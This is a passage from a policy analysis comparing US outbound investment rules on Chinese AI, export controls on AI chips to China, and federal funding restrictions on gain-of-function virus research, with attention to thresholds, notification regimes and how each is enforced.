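The programme, which President Biden ordered in August 2023, covers American investment in semiconductors, quantum computing and AI in mainland China, Hong Kong and Macau. US Treasury's *Provisions Pertaining to U.S. Investments in Certain National Security Technologies and Products* (2024), which sets out the final rule, explains that American investors give a company management help, contacts with skilled staff, higher standing and easier access to further finance, as well as money. Treasury is concerned that China could use these benefits to develop military technology faster.

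The rule covers stakes in private companies, convertible loans, joint ventures and new businesses, but not ordinary purchases of publicly traded shares. Other exceptions include buying out a Chinese owner, transactions within a corporate group, and investing in a fund that promises by contract not to put the money into covered deals. American investors must also report deals by foreign companies they control, and take all reasonable steps to stop those companies from making banned ones.

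### How the rule sorts AI deals

Americans may not invest in a Chinese company that develops an AI system trained with more than 10^25 operations, or more than 10^24 if the system is trained primarily on biological sequence data. If training took more than 10^23 operations and stayed below these limits, they may invest but must notify Treasury. According to the National Law Review, 10^23 was the lowest notice threshold that Treasury had proposed.

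A system's purpose can also bring a deal under the rule, however little compute the developer used. The ban applies if the developer designed the system exclusively for military, government intelligence or mass surveillance purposes, or intends it for them. Notice is required if the developer designed it partly for those purposes, or intends it for cybersecurity, digital forensics, penetration testing (probing computer defences by attacking them) or controlling robots. A company that only adapts another developer's model for its own internal, non-commercial use generally triggers neither the ban nor the notice requirement.

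Suppose an American venture fund buys a $5 million stake in each of three private Chinese companies, which trained their models with 10^22, 10^24 and 10^26 operations. The table shows what the fund must do, depending on the kind of model.

| Training compute | General-purpose model | Model for controlling robots | Model trained mainly on biological sequences | Model exclusively for military use |
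|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^22 | Nothing | Notify | Nothing | Banned |
| 10^24 | Notify | Notify | Notify, but banned at any higher figure | Banned |
| 10^26 | Banned | Banned | Banned | Banned |

The outcome depends on what the fund knows, or should know, when it invests. If the company at 10^24 later trains a model with 10^26 operations, the fund doesn't have to sell its stake, provided it didn't know about the plan, even if some of its $5 million helped pay for the larger run. But the fund could not join the company's next funding round, because Treasury judges each round separately.

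### Notice after the deal has closed

An investor has 30 days after completing a deal to file a notice. If it learns only later that the rule covered the deal, it has 30 days from then. Notification under the rule is only a reporting duty, with no waiting period and no approval or rejection by Treasury. Treasury can void a banned deal or order the investor to sell, but the rule gives it no such power over a deal that required only notice.

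Breaking either part of the rule can lead to a civil fine, and Treasury can refer criminal violations to the Attorney General. Treasury considers whether the investor came forward voluntarily.

Treasury expects the notices to show where American capital is going and to help officials decide whether to use existing powers or write new rules. Some commenters asked Treasury to drop the notices, and one argued that they would not address the threat. They don't address it directly, since a notice can't stop money that has already moved, but they may help officials enforce the ban. An investor in a company whose AI system falls just below the 10^25-operation threshold has to describe the company and its technology, so officials who doubt the compute figure know which company to investigate.

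### Where Treasury drew the line, and who can check it

Biden's order told Treasury to require notice of investments in technologies that "may contribute" to the threat to national security, and to ban investments in those that pose a "particularly acute" threat. Treasury wanted to cover AI systems with military potential but not products meant only for consumers. It concluded that any system trained with more than 10^23 operations was sophisticated enough to contribute to military, intelligence or surveillance capabilities. For the same reason, it refused to exempt whole sectors, although one commenter worried about investment in healthcare, education and agriculture.

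Other commenters wanted Treasury to use compute alone, arguing that investors would struggle to tell a system designed for military use from one designed exclusively for it. Treasury kept both the compute and intended-use tests, but agreed that a compute threshold would sometimes save investors from judging a developer's intentions.

Compute is a more definite measure than intention, but outsiders can't observe either one. Investors told Treasury that they would have to rely on a target company's unverified answers, because much of the information they needed would be available only to the company. They asked not to be penalized if they relied on those answers in good faith.

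Treasury refused to count only what investors already knew, arguing that this would encourage them not to ask. An investor must make a "reasonable and diligent inquiry", which officials judge on all the circumstances. If there are no warning signs, the investor may ask the company for contractual assurances.

Treasury also declined to publish a list of the Chinese companies covered, because a list would soon be out of date and companies could restructure to get off it. It added that investors in young companies have more detailed and recent information than the government does. In Shavell's terms, this is a reason to leave the judgement to investors and penalise their mistakes afterwards. But the Chinese developer knows more about its compute than either investors or the government, and American officials cannot inspect its data centres.

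Treasury closed some obvious ways around the thresholds. A developer that combines several smaller models must add up the compute used for all of them. If it trains a model by transferring knowledge from another, the compute for both counts. These rules also make the thresholds harder to apply, because an investor may need a compute figure that another company has never published.

Two levels of restriction also give investors a reason to make a banned deal look like a reportable one. One commenter asked Treasury to require only notice when an American invests in a holding company that depends financially on a Chinese developer. Treasury replied that investors could then avoid the ban by investing through an intermediate company. Several commenters suggested licensing individual deals. Treasury offers an exemption for deals in the national interest, but expects to grant it only in exceptional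 circumstances.

### About 100 notices and one fine

Treasury received approximately 100 notices in the programme's first 21 months, according to US Treasury's *Outbound Investment Security Program Regulations* (2026). They came from venture capital firms, asset managers, investment banks, individual investors and entrepreneurs, and concerned semiconductors and AI. That is about one a week, which the office should be able to read without strain. Finding unreported deals is probably harder, and nobody knows how many there were. Treasury's summary does not give the value of the notified deals or the number that involved AI.

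Treasury has issued only one penalty so far, a $200,000 fine against Amidi, the parent company of the startup investor Plug and Play Tech Center. On 19 April 2025, a Chinese fund controlled by Amidi invested about $92,478 in Noematrix, a Shanghai company that develops AI for robots, and Amidi did not file a notice (*Treasury Issues First Penalty Under Outbound Investment Security Program, Fining Amidi $200,000*, 2026). Simpson Thacher's *Treasury Announces First Enforcement Penalty for Violation of the Outbound Investment Security* (2026) dates the penalty to July 2026, about 15 months after the deal, though Treasury did not announce it until October.

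Officials found the deal through routine monitoring, according to the Taiwanese news report *美國財政部開首筆對中AI投資罰單 投資人未申報遭罰* (方, 2026). The investment was lawful, and the fine was for failing to report it. Treasury did not explain how it set the amount. If a notice cost $10,000 to prepare, the same fine would make filing worthwhile for any investor who thought the chance of being caught was above 5%. The case shows that officials can find a deal worth less than $100,000, but a single case is not enough to estimate the chance of being caught.

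The rule has been less effective against companies that move abroad. The American venture firm Benchmark Capital invested in Manus, a Chinese AI startup that moved its legal base to Singapore. Treasury struggled to justify reviewing the investment after the move, according to Rhodium Group's *Bessent Takes a Big Swing with Outbound Investment Controls* (2026). The rule identifies Chinese companies by where they are registered, where they have their headquarters or main place of business, and who owns them, and a startup can change some of these without changing its technology.

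Some investors had separated their American and Chinese businesses before the rule existed. Sequoia Capital, one of the largest American venture firms, announced in June 2023 that its Chinese arm would become an independent company. It cited confusion over the shared brand and conflicts between the companies it had invested in, though the US government was already discussing restrictions.

There are no figures for the deals investors abandoned because of the rule. American venture investment in China had already fallen steeply before 2025, so a further decline would not by itself show the rule's effect.

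### The 2025 statute and the proposed ban on all AI deals

Congress put the programme into statute on 18 December 2025 with the Comprehensive Outbound Investment National Security Act (COINS Act), part of the annual defence bill. Until then the programme had rested on the president's emergency powers, and one commenter had argued that those powers did not authorise it. The Act settled the question of authority but left the existing rule unchanged until Treasury writes a new one, according to HSF Kramer's *Codifying the Outbound Investment Security Program* (2026).

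The Act also requires Treasury to set up a confidential process for asking whether the ban covers a proposed investment, according to the law firm Latham & Watkins. Officials would then learn of some doubtful deals in time to prevent them.

Treasury proposed the new rule on 22 October 2026. It would ban American investment in covered companies that develop any AI system, according to WilmerHale's *Treasury Proposes Major Expansion of Outbound Investment Rules to Restrict US Investments* (2026). The proposal calls AI "super intelligence", the Trump administration's preferred name, but the term is not limited to systems beyond human ability. All three investments in the example above would become unlawful. So would Amidi's, because the proposed minimum is $50,000, according to *US Treasury proposes a rule to crack down on high-tech investments* (Wiseman and Tang, 2026).

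Rhodium Group says Treasury dropped the compute thresholds because AI is advancing too fast for a single benchmark to identify advanced models. The new definition covers almost anything that runs on a model, including agent software, industrial robots, self-driving vehicles and drones. The proposal also responds to the Manus case by covering companies that a Chinese person can direct, wherever their headquarters are. Outside AI, it would prohibit deals that otherwise need only a notice if the target is on the Pentagon's list of Chinese military companies. American executives at foreign companies would have to report notifiable deals that they knowingly direct.

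The programme would also extend to Cuba, Iran, North Korea and Russia, and to supercomputing, hypersonic systems and biotechnology. Comments close on 7 December 2026, and the Act requires a final rule by 13 March 2027. The present rule remains in force in the meantime, and the new one would not apply to past deals, according to *Treasury’s Proposed Outbound Investment Rule Adds Biotech and AI Prohibitions* (2026).

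Under a complete ban, investors would still need to find out whether a company develops AI, but not how much compute it used, which they found hardest to determine. The ban would have the disadvantage of covering many harmless products, including the consumer software that Treasury tried to leave out in 2024. Treasury would also stop receiving notices about AI investments.

The illustrative model of 1,000 projects suggests why a government in this position might still prefer a ban. If notices arrive only after closing, all ten harmful projects go ahead and the 990 harmless ones each lose 2 by filing, so the total loss is 10H + 1,980. The loss under a ban is H + 89,100, which is smaller once H passes about 9,700. If officials can instead review every filing in advance and block the harmful projects, the ban does better only when H is above 45,700. Between those two figures, requiring notice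 before closing, with a power to block like the one CFIUS has over foreign takeovers, would work better than either part of the present rule.

The model assumes that a blocked investment does no harm. But a Chinese company that loses an American backer may find a European or Chinese one, in which case the ban prevents less harm than estimated. Rhodium Group expects Washington to press its trading partners to adopt matching restrictions.

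Treasury proposed to ban investment in much of China's biotechnology industry from the start, including companies that make medicines and biofuels, mostly without technical limits. Rhodium Group had expected it to require notice of biotechnology investments at first, so that officials could learn which ones were risky, and to ban at most a few kinds with clear military uses. Earlier officials had hesitated to cover the industry because they did not know how to define a sensitive investment.

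## Export controls on AI chips

The Commerce Department has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. The rules formally require a licence, but for more than three years they were close to a ban, because officials reviewed applications under a "presumption of denial" and refused almost all of them. ArentFox Schiff's *Summary of ECCN Changes* (2022) lists one exception, for items going to chip factories in China that belong to companies headquartered in the United States. The government extended export controls to AI models in June 2026.

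### The 2022 limits and the slower connection

Under the 2022 rule, a chip needed a licence only if it reached both a threshold for processing performance and a threshold of 600 gigabytes per second for exchanging data with other chips. Connection speed matters because chips training a model together must keep passing results to one another.

Nvidia, the American company that designs most of the world's AI chips, made a version of its A100 chip for China, the A800, by cutting the connection speed from 600 to 400 gigabytes per second while keeping the same processing performance. It then did the same with the more powerful H100 to make the H800. The slower connections made training somewhat less efficient. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained its V3 model, one of the strongest open models of its time, on 2,048 H800s.

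The government took a year to respond. In October 2023 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs export controls at the Commerce Department, dropped connection speed as a test. Nvidia had designed its chips for China to stay within that limit, according to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University.

The new rule used total processing performance, a score based on how many operations a chip performs per second. According to Export Compliance Daily, a chip now needed a licence if it scored at least 4,800, whatever its connection speed, or if it scored at least 1,600 and had a high performance density, which is its score divided by its area. The density test was meant to stop companies from buying many small chips instead of a few large ones. Three chips that each score 1,600 match one that scores 4,800. If each of the three measures 250 square millimetres, its density is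 6.4, above the limit of 5.92, and it needs a licence. If each measures 800 square millimetres, its density is 2 and it doesn't need one, but the buyer pays for over three times as much silicon to do the same work.

| Chip | Performance score | Connection speed (GB/s) | Performance density | 2022 rule | 2023 rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 4,992 | 600 | 6.0 | Licence | Licence |
| A800 | 4,992 | 400 | 6.0 | No licence | Licence |
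| H100 | 15,824 | 900 | 19.4 | Licence | Licence |
| H800 | 15,824 | 400 | 19.4 | No licence | Licence |
| H20 | 2,368 | 900 | 2.9 | No licence | No licence |

BIS also added a notification requirement for chips just below the near-ban's new limits. An exporter who wanted to sell one to China had to tell the government first, and officials had 25 days to decide whether the sale could go ahead or needed a licence. Mondaq, a legal news service, calls this range a "grey zone".

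Nvidia's next chip for China, the H20, also stayed below the grey zone. Exporters had to give notice for chips that scored 2,400 or more, except at very low densities, and for chips that scored 1,600 or more with a density of at least 3.2. The H20 scored 2,368 and had a density of 2.9, so Nvidia could sell it without filing anything. Unlike with mergers, one product's published specifications are enough to show the bunching, and the purpose is hardly in dispute. *Congress Enters the Chip Wars* (Khawam 2026) describes the H20 as a chip that Nvidia designed specifically to fall below the restrictions.

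The H20 was much weaker than the H100 for training, but its memory was faster, which helps when running finished models for users. The rule's limits did not include memory speed.

### Case-by-case licences

The Trump administration stopped sales of Nvidia's H20 chip to China in April 2025 and allowed them again about three months later. In December it said it would also permit sales of the H200, a far more powerful chip. David Sacks, the White House adviser on AI, argued that the United States would keep more leverage if Chinese AI ran on American chips than if China built its own. In January 2026 BIS replaced the presumption of denial with case-by-case review for the H200 and a comparable AMD chip.

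The January rule requires exporters to certify, among other things, that their Chinese buyers know who their own customers are and can keep out military users. It also caps shipments of each chip to China at half of the chip's American sales. Khawam estimates that cap at nearly 900,000 chips as powerful as the H200. Researchers at the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, doubted that anyone could verify the certifications, since a buyer can move chips once they are inside China.

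Licence review gave officials information about proposed chip sales to China. In November 2026 Brian Mast, the Republican chair of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, used a power in the export control statute to publish licence data. Companies had asked to sell 3.4 million AI chips to China, and BIS had approved more than 879,000, or about 26% (House Foreign Affairs Committee, *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority*, 2026). The approved buyers included Alibaba and Tencent, which the Pentagon lists as Chinese military companies. Officials could hardly have learned this much under the presumption of denial, because an exporter who is sure of refusal has little reason to apply. A regulator can learn as much from a licence requirement as from a notification regime, provided that applicants think they have a chance of approval.

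Officials then have to use what they learn, and they reportedly did not. According to a *New York Times* investigation, summarised in Times of AI's *NYT* (2026), BIS cleared a Beijing company with an empty office and ties to a blacklisted firm to assemble H200 servers. The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* reports, citing three unnamed people, that Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, pressed staff to speed up approvals. *Nvidia H200 sales to China were fast-tracked by a top US official* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that other agencies sometimes objected. If these reports are right, a high proportion of harmful filings may have passed review.

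Approvals are also a poor guide to deliveries. Kessler told Congress in July 2026 that there had been "minimal exports" of H200s so far (AsiaOne, *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips*, 2026). By then Beijing was using its own import licences to hold the chips back. The first deliveries to ByteDance and Tencent came in August, and most of each company's American allowance, reportedly up to 100,000 chips, had to stay outside mainland China (James, *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*, 2026).

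### Chips that reached China anyway

Smugglers don't report their shipments to regulators, so estimates of chip diversion have wide ranges. CNAS researchers estimated in 2025, from public information, that smugglers took between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with a median estimate of 140,000.

On 8 December 2026, American prosecutors announced charges against three men, two of whom they had first charged in March, for conspiring to divert servers containing Nvidia chips to China (U.S. Department of Justice, *Three Defendants Charged In Superseding Indictment With Conspiring To Divert U.S. Technology*, 2026). The servers were worth about $2.5 billion (Faisal, *US Charges Three Men Over Alleged $2.5 Billion Nvidia Server Diversion*, 2026). If a server with eight chips costs between $300,000 and $500,000, that is 40,000 to 67,000 chips. Prosecutors have yet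 to prove the charges, and the alleged diversion may not all have happened in 2024, but a single scheme of that size would suggest that the bottom of the CNAS range is too low.

According to The Korea Times' *US indicts three on smuggling Nvidia chips to China* (2026), prosecutors also allege that the group set up replica servers for American inspectors to see after the real ones had gone to China, so an inspector who only counted servers would have found nothing wrong.

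Prosecutors say some of the servers were for Megaspeed, a cloud computing company in Singapore, and its customers. Whether a controlled chip needs a licence depends partly on its destination, so a seller may not have to apply for one to ship to Singapore, even if the buyer plans to send the chips on. Commerce Department investigators began looking at Megaspeed in 2024, according to Public Trust Tracker's *Commerce Department's Megaspeed export-control inquiry and its transfer to the Justice Department* (2026). In May 2025 they asked Nvidia for its Megaspeed sales records, and the next month Nvidia stopped selling to the company.

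BIS can send an exporter an "is informed" letter, which requires a licence for sales to a particular customer and so works much like a call-in power. *‘Troubling and potentially telling’* (Gioino, 2026) reports that Nvidia says it received no such letter about Megaspeed, and that the chairman of the Senate Banking Committee has demanded a list of all the letters BIS has sent since January 2025. If Nvidia is right, the government suspected Megaspeed for about a year without sending Nvidia a letter.

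Congress questioned Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, in the first week of December 2026. In a prepared statement, Huang wrote that to the best of his knowledge Megaspeed had not diverted chips to China. Accounts of what he conceded under oath differ. Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat on the House Foreign Affairs Committee, said Huang agreed that some Nvidia chips had been diverted to China. The Republican summary, the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Top Five Takeaways From Jensen Huang's Transcribed Interview* (2026), records only that he had seen reports of smuggling and did not deny it. In neither account does he concede that Megaspeed diverted chips. He also could not recall how many chips Nvidia had sold to Megaspeed or what checks it had made on the company.

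At a Senate hearing two days later, Elizabeth Warren accused Huang of lying to the public and to investors, according to Hendrix's (2026) *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*. The December indictment charges three individuals and does not charge Nvidia or Megaspeed.

Renting access to chips abroad is simpler than smuggling them into China. Senators at the same hearing cited reports that Chinese developers were using advanced chips in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand over the internet, without bringing the chips into China. BIS issued a rule against such remote access on 16 November 2026, more than four years after the first chip controls.

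### What the controls achieved

Chinese developers are, by their own account, short of computing power. At a conference in January 2026, Alibaba's top AI scientist put the chance of a Chinese company leading the world in AI within five years at 20% at most, and gave the shortage as the main reason. Khawam adds that Huawei's chips remain well behind Nvidia's in performance and in the number Chinese factories can make. Some of this evidence comes from people who want the controls to continue, such as Matt Pottinger, a former deputy national security adviser. China might also have lagged in chipmaking without the controls.

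Rough arithmetic suggests that a ban can still hold a rival back even if some chips are smuggled. Khawam's figures imply that Chinese factories would make the equivalent of about 450,000 H200s in 2026. If smugglers added 140,000 chips, the median estimate for 2024, China would have about 590,000. If BIS licensed sales up to the cap and Beijing allowed all the imports, China would have 1.35 million without any smuggling. This comparison counts all chips equally, which overstates the contribution of older smuggled chips.

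One drawback of the controls was that buyers stockpiled chips that were still legal. In August 2023, two months before the A800 and H800 became restricted, the *Financial Times* reported that Chinese internet companies had ordered $5 billion of Nvidia chips. Each redesign gave buyers another chance to stockpile.

Beijing has also pushed its companies towards Chinese chips. It told them not to buy the H20 after Washington allowed sales again, and it reportedly approves H200 imports only if the buyer also buys domestic chips. James concludes that the H200 arrived too late, because Chinese suppliers had already taken the market. Sacks would count this as proof that the controls backfired, but Beijing wanted its own chip industry long before 2022, and the sudden reversals of 2025 probably did as much as the controls to convince Chinese buyers that American supply was unreliable.

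### The line inside a ban

If a ban sets a numerical threshold, people will aim just below it, as merger lawyers do with filing thresholds. BIS knew about the A800 and H20 chips because Nvidia sells its products openly, yet it still took about a year to restrict the A800 and a year and a half to stop the H20. A ban on training runs above 10^26 FLOP would be harder to police, because a developer who trains just under the limit has no product specifications to publish and nothing to file.

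The AI OVERWATCH Act, which the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved by 42 votes to 2 in January 2026, tries to stop chipmakers from designing around export limits. It would require BIS to refuse all exports to China of chips more powerful than the H200. For the H200 and similar chips, BIS would have to notify Congress at least 30 days before granting a licence, and Congress could block the sale by resolution. Any chip that first goes on the market after 1 January 2026 and reaches the lower, notification limit would also be banned, so a chipmaker would gain nothing by designing a new product to fall between the two limits.

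The notification half of the bill copies the law on arms sales. Members of Congress have introduced about 300 resolutions against arms sales since 1976, and none has blocked a sale. Khawam argues that Congress's real influence comes earlier, when the State Department informally tells the committees about a planned sale and generally waits if a senior member objects. That gives Congress a say before the official review period starts, but only as long as officials choose to keep up the custom.

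Chipmakers could still avoid the anti-redesign clause by designing chips below its lower limit. The H20 probably falls below that limit on processing power, though the bill's separate limits on memory speed might cover it.

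## The funding pause on risky virus research and the review that replaced it

American policy on risky virus research, like the rules on AI chips, moved from a near-ban to case-by-case review, but it has since returned to a ban. The government stopped funding certain experiments in October 2014 and resumed in December 2017 for those that passed a special review. It paused a wider class of work in May 2025 and replaced that pause with a permanent funding ban in July 2026.

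In gain-of-function research, scientists give a microbe new or stronger traits. Supporters say this helps predict which natural viruses could start a pandemic. Critics fear that an altered virus could escape from a laboratory, or that someone could misuse the published results. At each stage the government acted mainly as a funder, so an experiment it refused to fund usually remained legal if someone else paid for it.

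### The 2014 pause

In the summer of 2014, government scientists sent live anthrax bacteria to another laboratory by mistake, and others found forgotten vials of live smallpox virus in a cold room. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main federal funder of medical research, cited such incidents in *Funding Pause for Certain Types of Gain-of-Function Research Projects* (2014). The pause covered new federal funding for experiments expected to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful or better able to spread through the air between mammals.

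NIH first identified 18 projects that might be affected and wrote to the lead researchers, asking them to assess whether the pause applied to their own work, according to its parent department, the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS). The final number was 21, according to *Public Health Preparedness* (2023) by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress. NIH later exempted 10 of the 21 on the grounds that the country urgently needed the work for public health or national security, so the pause had stopped a good deal of research that officials themselves thought should continue.

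The White House also encouraged scientists to stop such experiments voluntarily, whoever funded them, according to BioWorld's *Regulatory front* (2014). Scientific American's *U.S. Suspends Risky Disease Research* described many researchers as unsure how to proceed. Part of the difficulty was that the pause applied, according to the Congressional Research Service, to projects intended to strengthen a virus. A scientist can describe the same experiment as having a different aim, although there is no good evidence of how often anyone did.

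BioCentury's *U.S. calls pathogen research timeout* (2014) reported that officials expected to finish their assessment in 2015. But the pause had no end date and was to last until the government adopted a new policy, which took 38 months. Unlike a merger authority with a 30-day deadline, the officials lost nothing by being late. Two bird flu projects that NIH had first funded in 2013 did not get permission to continue until 2018.

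### Review by referral

While the pause was in force, the government asked the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB), a panel of outside experts, what should replace it. In 2016 the board concluded that only a small subset of gain-of-function research was risky enough to need extra oversight. It recommended a review of that subset before funding, and some form of oversight for the same work when it was privately funded. The government adopted the first recommendation but not the second.

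The new system, based on White House guidance on "Potential Pandemic Pathogen Care and Oversight", is usually called P3CO. It covered microbes that scientists had made more transmissible or more harmful and that were likely to spread uncontrollably among people and cause serious illness or death. It did not cover viruses found in nature, disease surveillance or vaccine development.

Before funding a proposal, an agency had to decide whether the work was "reasonably anticipated to create, transfer, or use" such a microbe. If so, the agency sent the proposal to a review group at HHS. The group considered whether the benefits justified the risks, whether a safer method could answer the same question, and whether the laboratory could do the work safely. The agency could reject the group's recommendation. For the proposals that reached the group, P3CO worked much like a licence requirement, since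 no money was available until the review ended.

Very few proposals reached the group. By September 2022 it had reviewed three, all on influenza and all from NIH's National Institute of Allergy and Infectious Diseases (NIAID). Two were the bird flu projects left over from the pause. The group found the third acceptable with extra safeguards, but NIH funded it only after the researchers switched to methods that fell outside P3CO. GAO's *High Risk Research* (2026) reports that the total had reached four by July 2025. Researchers had changed three of the four projects or removed parts of them, and the government did not fund the other.

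For comparison, NIH supported 200 to 300 projects a year from 2017 to 2024 on a list of especially dangerous microbes and toxins. Most did not involve strengthening a microbe or toxin, so the total is not a count of missed referrals, but it shows how small a part of the field the group saw.

### Why so few projects were referred

The review group could examine only what a funding agency chose to send. If the agency decided that a proposal did not need review, nobody outside the agency checked that decision. Merger filing systems also let companies judge first whether they need to file, but officials can later verify the price of a deal. Under P3CO, the duty to send a proposal for review depended on a forecast of what the experiment would produce.

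The forecast had no agreed standard. One expert told GAO that "reasonably anticipated" could mean "more likely than not" to some people and "certain" to others. Officials at HHS and the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) agreed that the wording left room for subjective judgement. NIH officials thought the criteria were clear enough, but NIAID had written its own guidance on when to refer a proposal, which GAO took as a sign that its staff needed more. Although that guidance told staff to refer doubtful cases, NIAID referred only a handful.

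NIH applied the definition to a grant that funded the EcoHealth Alliance, a non-profit organisation, to study coronaviruses found in bats. NIH officials decided that the grant was outside P3CO because nobody had shown that these viruses infected people, and because they did not expect the experiments to make the viruses more dangerous to people. NIH relied instead on its ordinary grant conditions, including one that required work on certain hybrid viruses to stop if their growth increased beyond a set amount. The decision may have been a correct reading of the rule, but the agency funding the work made it, and the review group had no chance to disagree.

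NSABB (2023), which the government had asked in February 2022 to assess the framework, came to similar conclusions. It found that NIH referred few projects and had a vague internal process, according to *NIH gain-of-function regulations are vague and secretive, advisers say*, an article by U.S. Right to Know, a campaign group critical of this research. HHS kept the reviewers' names secret, partly because staff had received threats, so GAO could not judge whether the reviewers had the right expertise.

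A low number of referrals can also mean that the rule changed what scientists proposed. When NIAID staff thought that a proposal needed departmental review, they let the researchers choose between going through the review, changing or removing the part that triggered it, and submitting a new proposal. Researchers who chose the second or third option were not counted as referrals. The rule worked without a review if the part they removed was dangerous, just as the old merger threshold discouraged far more mergers than the agencies blocked, but it prevented useful research if that part was harmless. NIH has not published how many researchers chose each option, so the four referrals could mean either that funders ignored the rule or that researchers took it seriously. GAO's finding about the missing standard is stronger evidence, because without a standard referrals would be unreliable in either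 case.

An AI law that required review of any training run "reasonably anticipated" to produce a dangerous capability would have the same weakness of relying on a forecast, and developers are bad at predicting new capabilities. A compute threshold avoids the forecast but also covers models that pose no danger.

### Rules that depend on a list

The government's Federal Select Agent Program also regulates laboratories, and it needs no forecast because it applies to any laboratory that holds a listed microbe or toxin. A laboratory can easily tell whether it has one, such as Ebola virus. If it does, it must register, accept inspections and have its staff pass background checks, whoever pays for the work.

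New pathogens are hard to add to the list. As of January 2023, the CDC had not added the virus that causes COVID-19, because hospitals and testing centres would then have had to report every positive sample, and the law let the government waive such duties for at most 60 days in an emergency. Officials therefore had to choose between slowing the pandemic response and leaving research on the virus outside the programme.

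The CDC did add one kind of hybrid to the programme in November 2021, which combined the COVID-19 virus with the older SARS virus. It acted after an official at a research institution voluntarily told the agency in April about a planned experiment, which the CDC had no power to make the institution disclose. But the rule was so narrow that the programme still did not cover the next case, a hybrid of two strains of the COVID-19 virus. Researchers at Boston University posted the results of their work on that hybrid in October 2022.

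### The pause of 2025

The White House issued a broader review policy in May 2024, to take effect a year later. *White House overhauls rules for risky pathogen studies* (Science, 2024) reported that the policy would have sent more studies to special review, though fewer than an earlier draft. Zimmer and Mueller (2024) interviewed two scientists who responded favourably. Marc Lipsitch, an epidemiologist who has long wanted stricter controls, gave the policy an A minus and called it clearer than the old guidance, but criticised its secrecy. Gigi Gronvall, a biosafety specialist who worries about impeding useful research, said its success would depend on how officials interpreted it.

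The policy was never tested, because in May 2025 President Trump ordered agencies to replace it and to suspend funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research" in the meantime. In June, NIH defined the term as research that makes an infectious agent or toxin more harmful or more transmissible, according to the University of Maine's *Biosafety* (2025). The 2014 pause had named three kinds of virus, but the new definition named no specific viruses and also covered microbes that could not cause a pandemic.

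NIH suspended 40 projects, about half of them on tuberculosis, according to Huxiu's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), a Chinese report on the policy. Tuberculosis spreads slowly and is treatable, so it is an odd main target for a rule prompted by fear of another pandemic. Some tuberculosis work might still deserve scrutiny, for instance if it made the bacteria resistant to drugs. NIH also stopped some antibody research not directly connected to a pathogen, which is harder to defend.

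The order had set deadlines for the replacement policy, but by September 2025 they had passed and no policy had appeared. Bryce Nickels, a geneticist who had advised NIH on the drafts, called this very disappointing in an interview with Reason (2025), which also reported signs that NIH was still funding risky virus research. If so, the pause was stopping tuberculosis studies while missing some of the work its supporters cared about most.

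### The funding ban of 2026

The replacement came in July 2026, more than 14 months after the order. In NIH's *Release of the U.S. Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), the agency's director called it the first explicit prohibition on dangerous gain-of-function research. *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) lists seven outcomes, such as making a microbe more transmissible, helping it resist treatment or bringing back an extinct one. Federal agencies may not fund work that seeks one of these outcomes, or has a "substantial risk" of achieving it, if serious harm to society could follow. Work that could "potentially" have such a result needs review by a single independent body.

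| Rule | What it covers | Who decides first whether a project is covered | Known effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pause, 2014 to 2017 | Influenza, SARS and MERS viruses | NIH, after asking the researchers | 21 projects stopped, 10 of them later exempted |
| P3CO review, from 2017 | Strengthened microbes likely to cause a pandemic | The funding agency | 4 projects referred, of which 3 changed and 1 went unfunded |
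| Pause, from 2025 | Any infectious agent or toxin | NIH | 40 projects stopped |
| Ban with review, 2026 | Any biological agent, judged by seven outcomes | The researcher, then the institution and the agency | Not yet known |

The new body has a narrower job than the P3CO group, which could approve a dangerous experiment if the benefits justified it and no safer method would work. The new body must make sure that a project does not meet the definition of banned research. The two bird flu projects approved in 2018, which involved making a virus more transmissible, would probably be ineligible for federal funding now.

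The policy addresses part of the referral problem. Researchers must state in writing whether their work is banned or reviewable, and an official at their institution must certify the application. The review body may audit up to 25% of the negative statements each year, so for the first time it can examine projects that nobody referred. Under the policy, research has the "potential" for a listed outcome if experts in the field would expect that outcome with more than trivial likelihood. This definition partly meets the standard GAO asked for in 2023. The policy gives no comparable definition of "substantial risk", although that term separates banned research from research that can apply for review.

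The penalties give researchers a reason to request reviews they may not need. A scientist who makes a wrong statement can lose up to five years of federal funding. Suppose a laboratory receives $400,000 a year, making the maximum penalty $2 million, and a review would cost it $50,000 in delay and paperwork. If officials audit a quarter of the statements that no review is needed, the laboratory does better to request one whenever it sees more than a 10% chance that an auditor would disagree with its statement. The review body is supposed to finish each review within 90 days, which will be hard if many laboratories do this. Other laboratories may drop the project and study something safer.

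Both experts who had welcomed the 2024 review rule were more critical of the ban. The Society of Environmental Journalists' *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* quotes Lipsitch as saying the policy could turn out anywhere from too permissive to too restrictive. Gronvall thought it was meant to discourage all infectious disease research. The American Society for Microbiology objected that the banned categories were broad enough to weaken the country's response to future outbreaks (ASM 2026). Its members depend on this funding, but Lipsitch's complaint about the wording is harder to discount because he has spent years arguing for tighter rules.

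Better wording would not settle whether a ban is right. In GAO's 2026 review of the research, nearly everyone agreed that such experiments could be dangerous, but no source identified an outbreak that had definitely come from one. Of eight experts GAO interviewed, four said the research had helped produce vaccines and treatments, and four said it had not. One of the eight was convinced that the research had caused the COVID-19 pandemic.

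NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) kept the suspended projects on hold until the agency had issued detailed guidance and the review body was set up. In mid-November 2026, 17 months after the suspension, Harvard Medical School's *Immediate*, a list of rule changes for researchers, still showed them as paused.

### Research without federal money

None of these rules stops a privately funded laboratory. When GAO asked White House officials how much of the riskiest work was privately funded, they could not say. They said the 2017 guidance covered only federal grants because they understood that federal money supported most of the research. GAO had recommended in 2009 that one federal body keep track of all high-security laboratories, and the White House disagreed.

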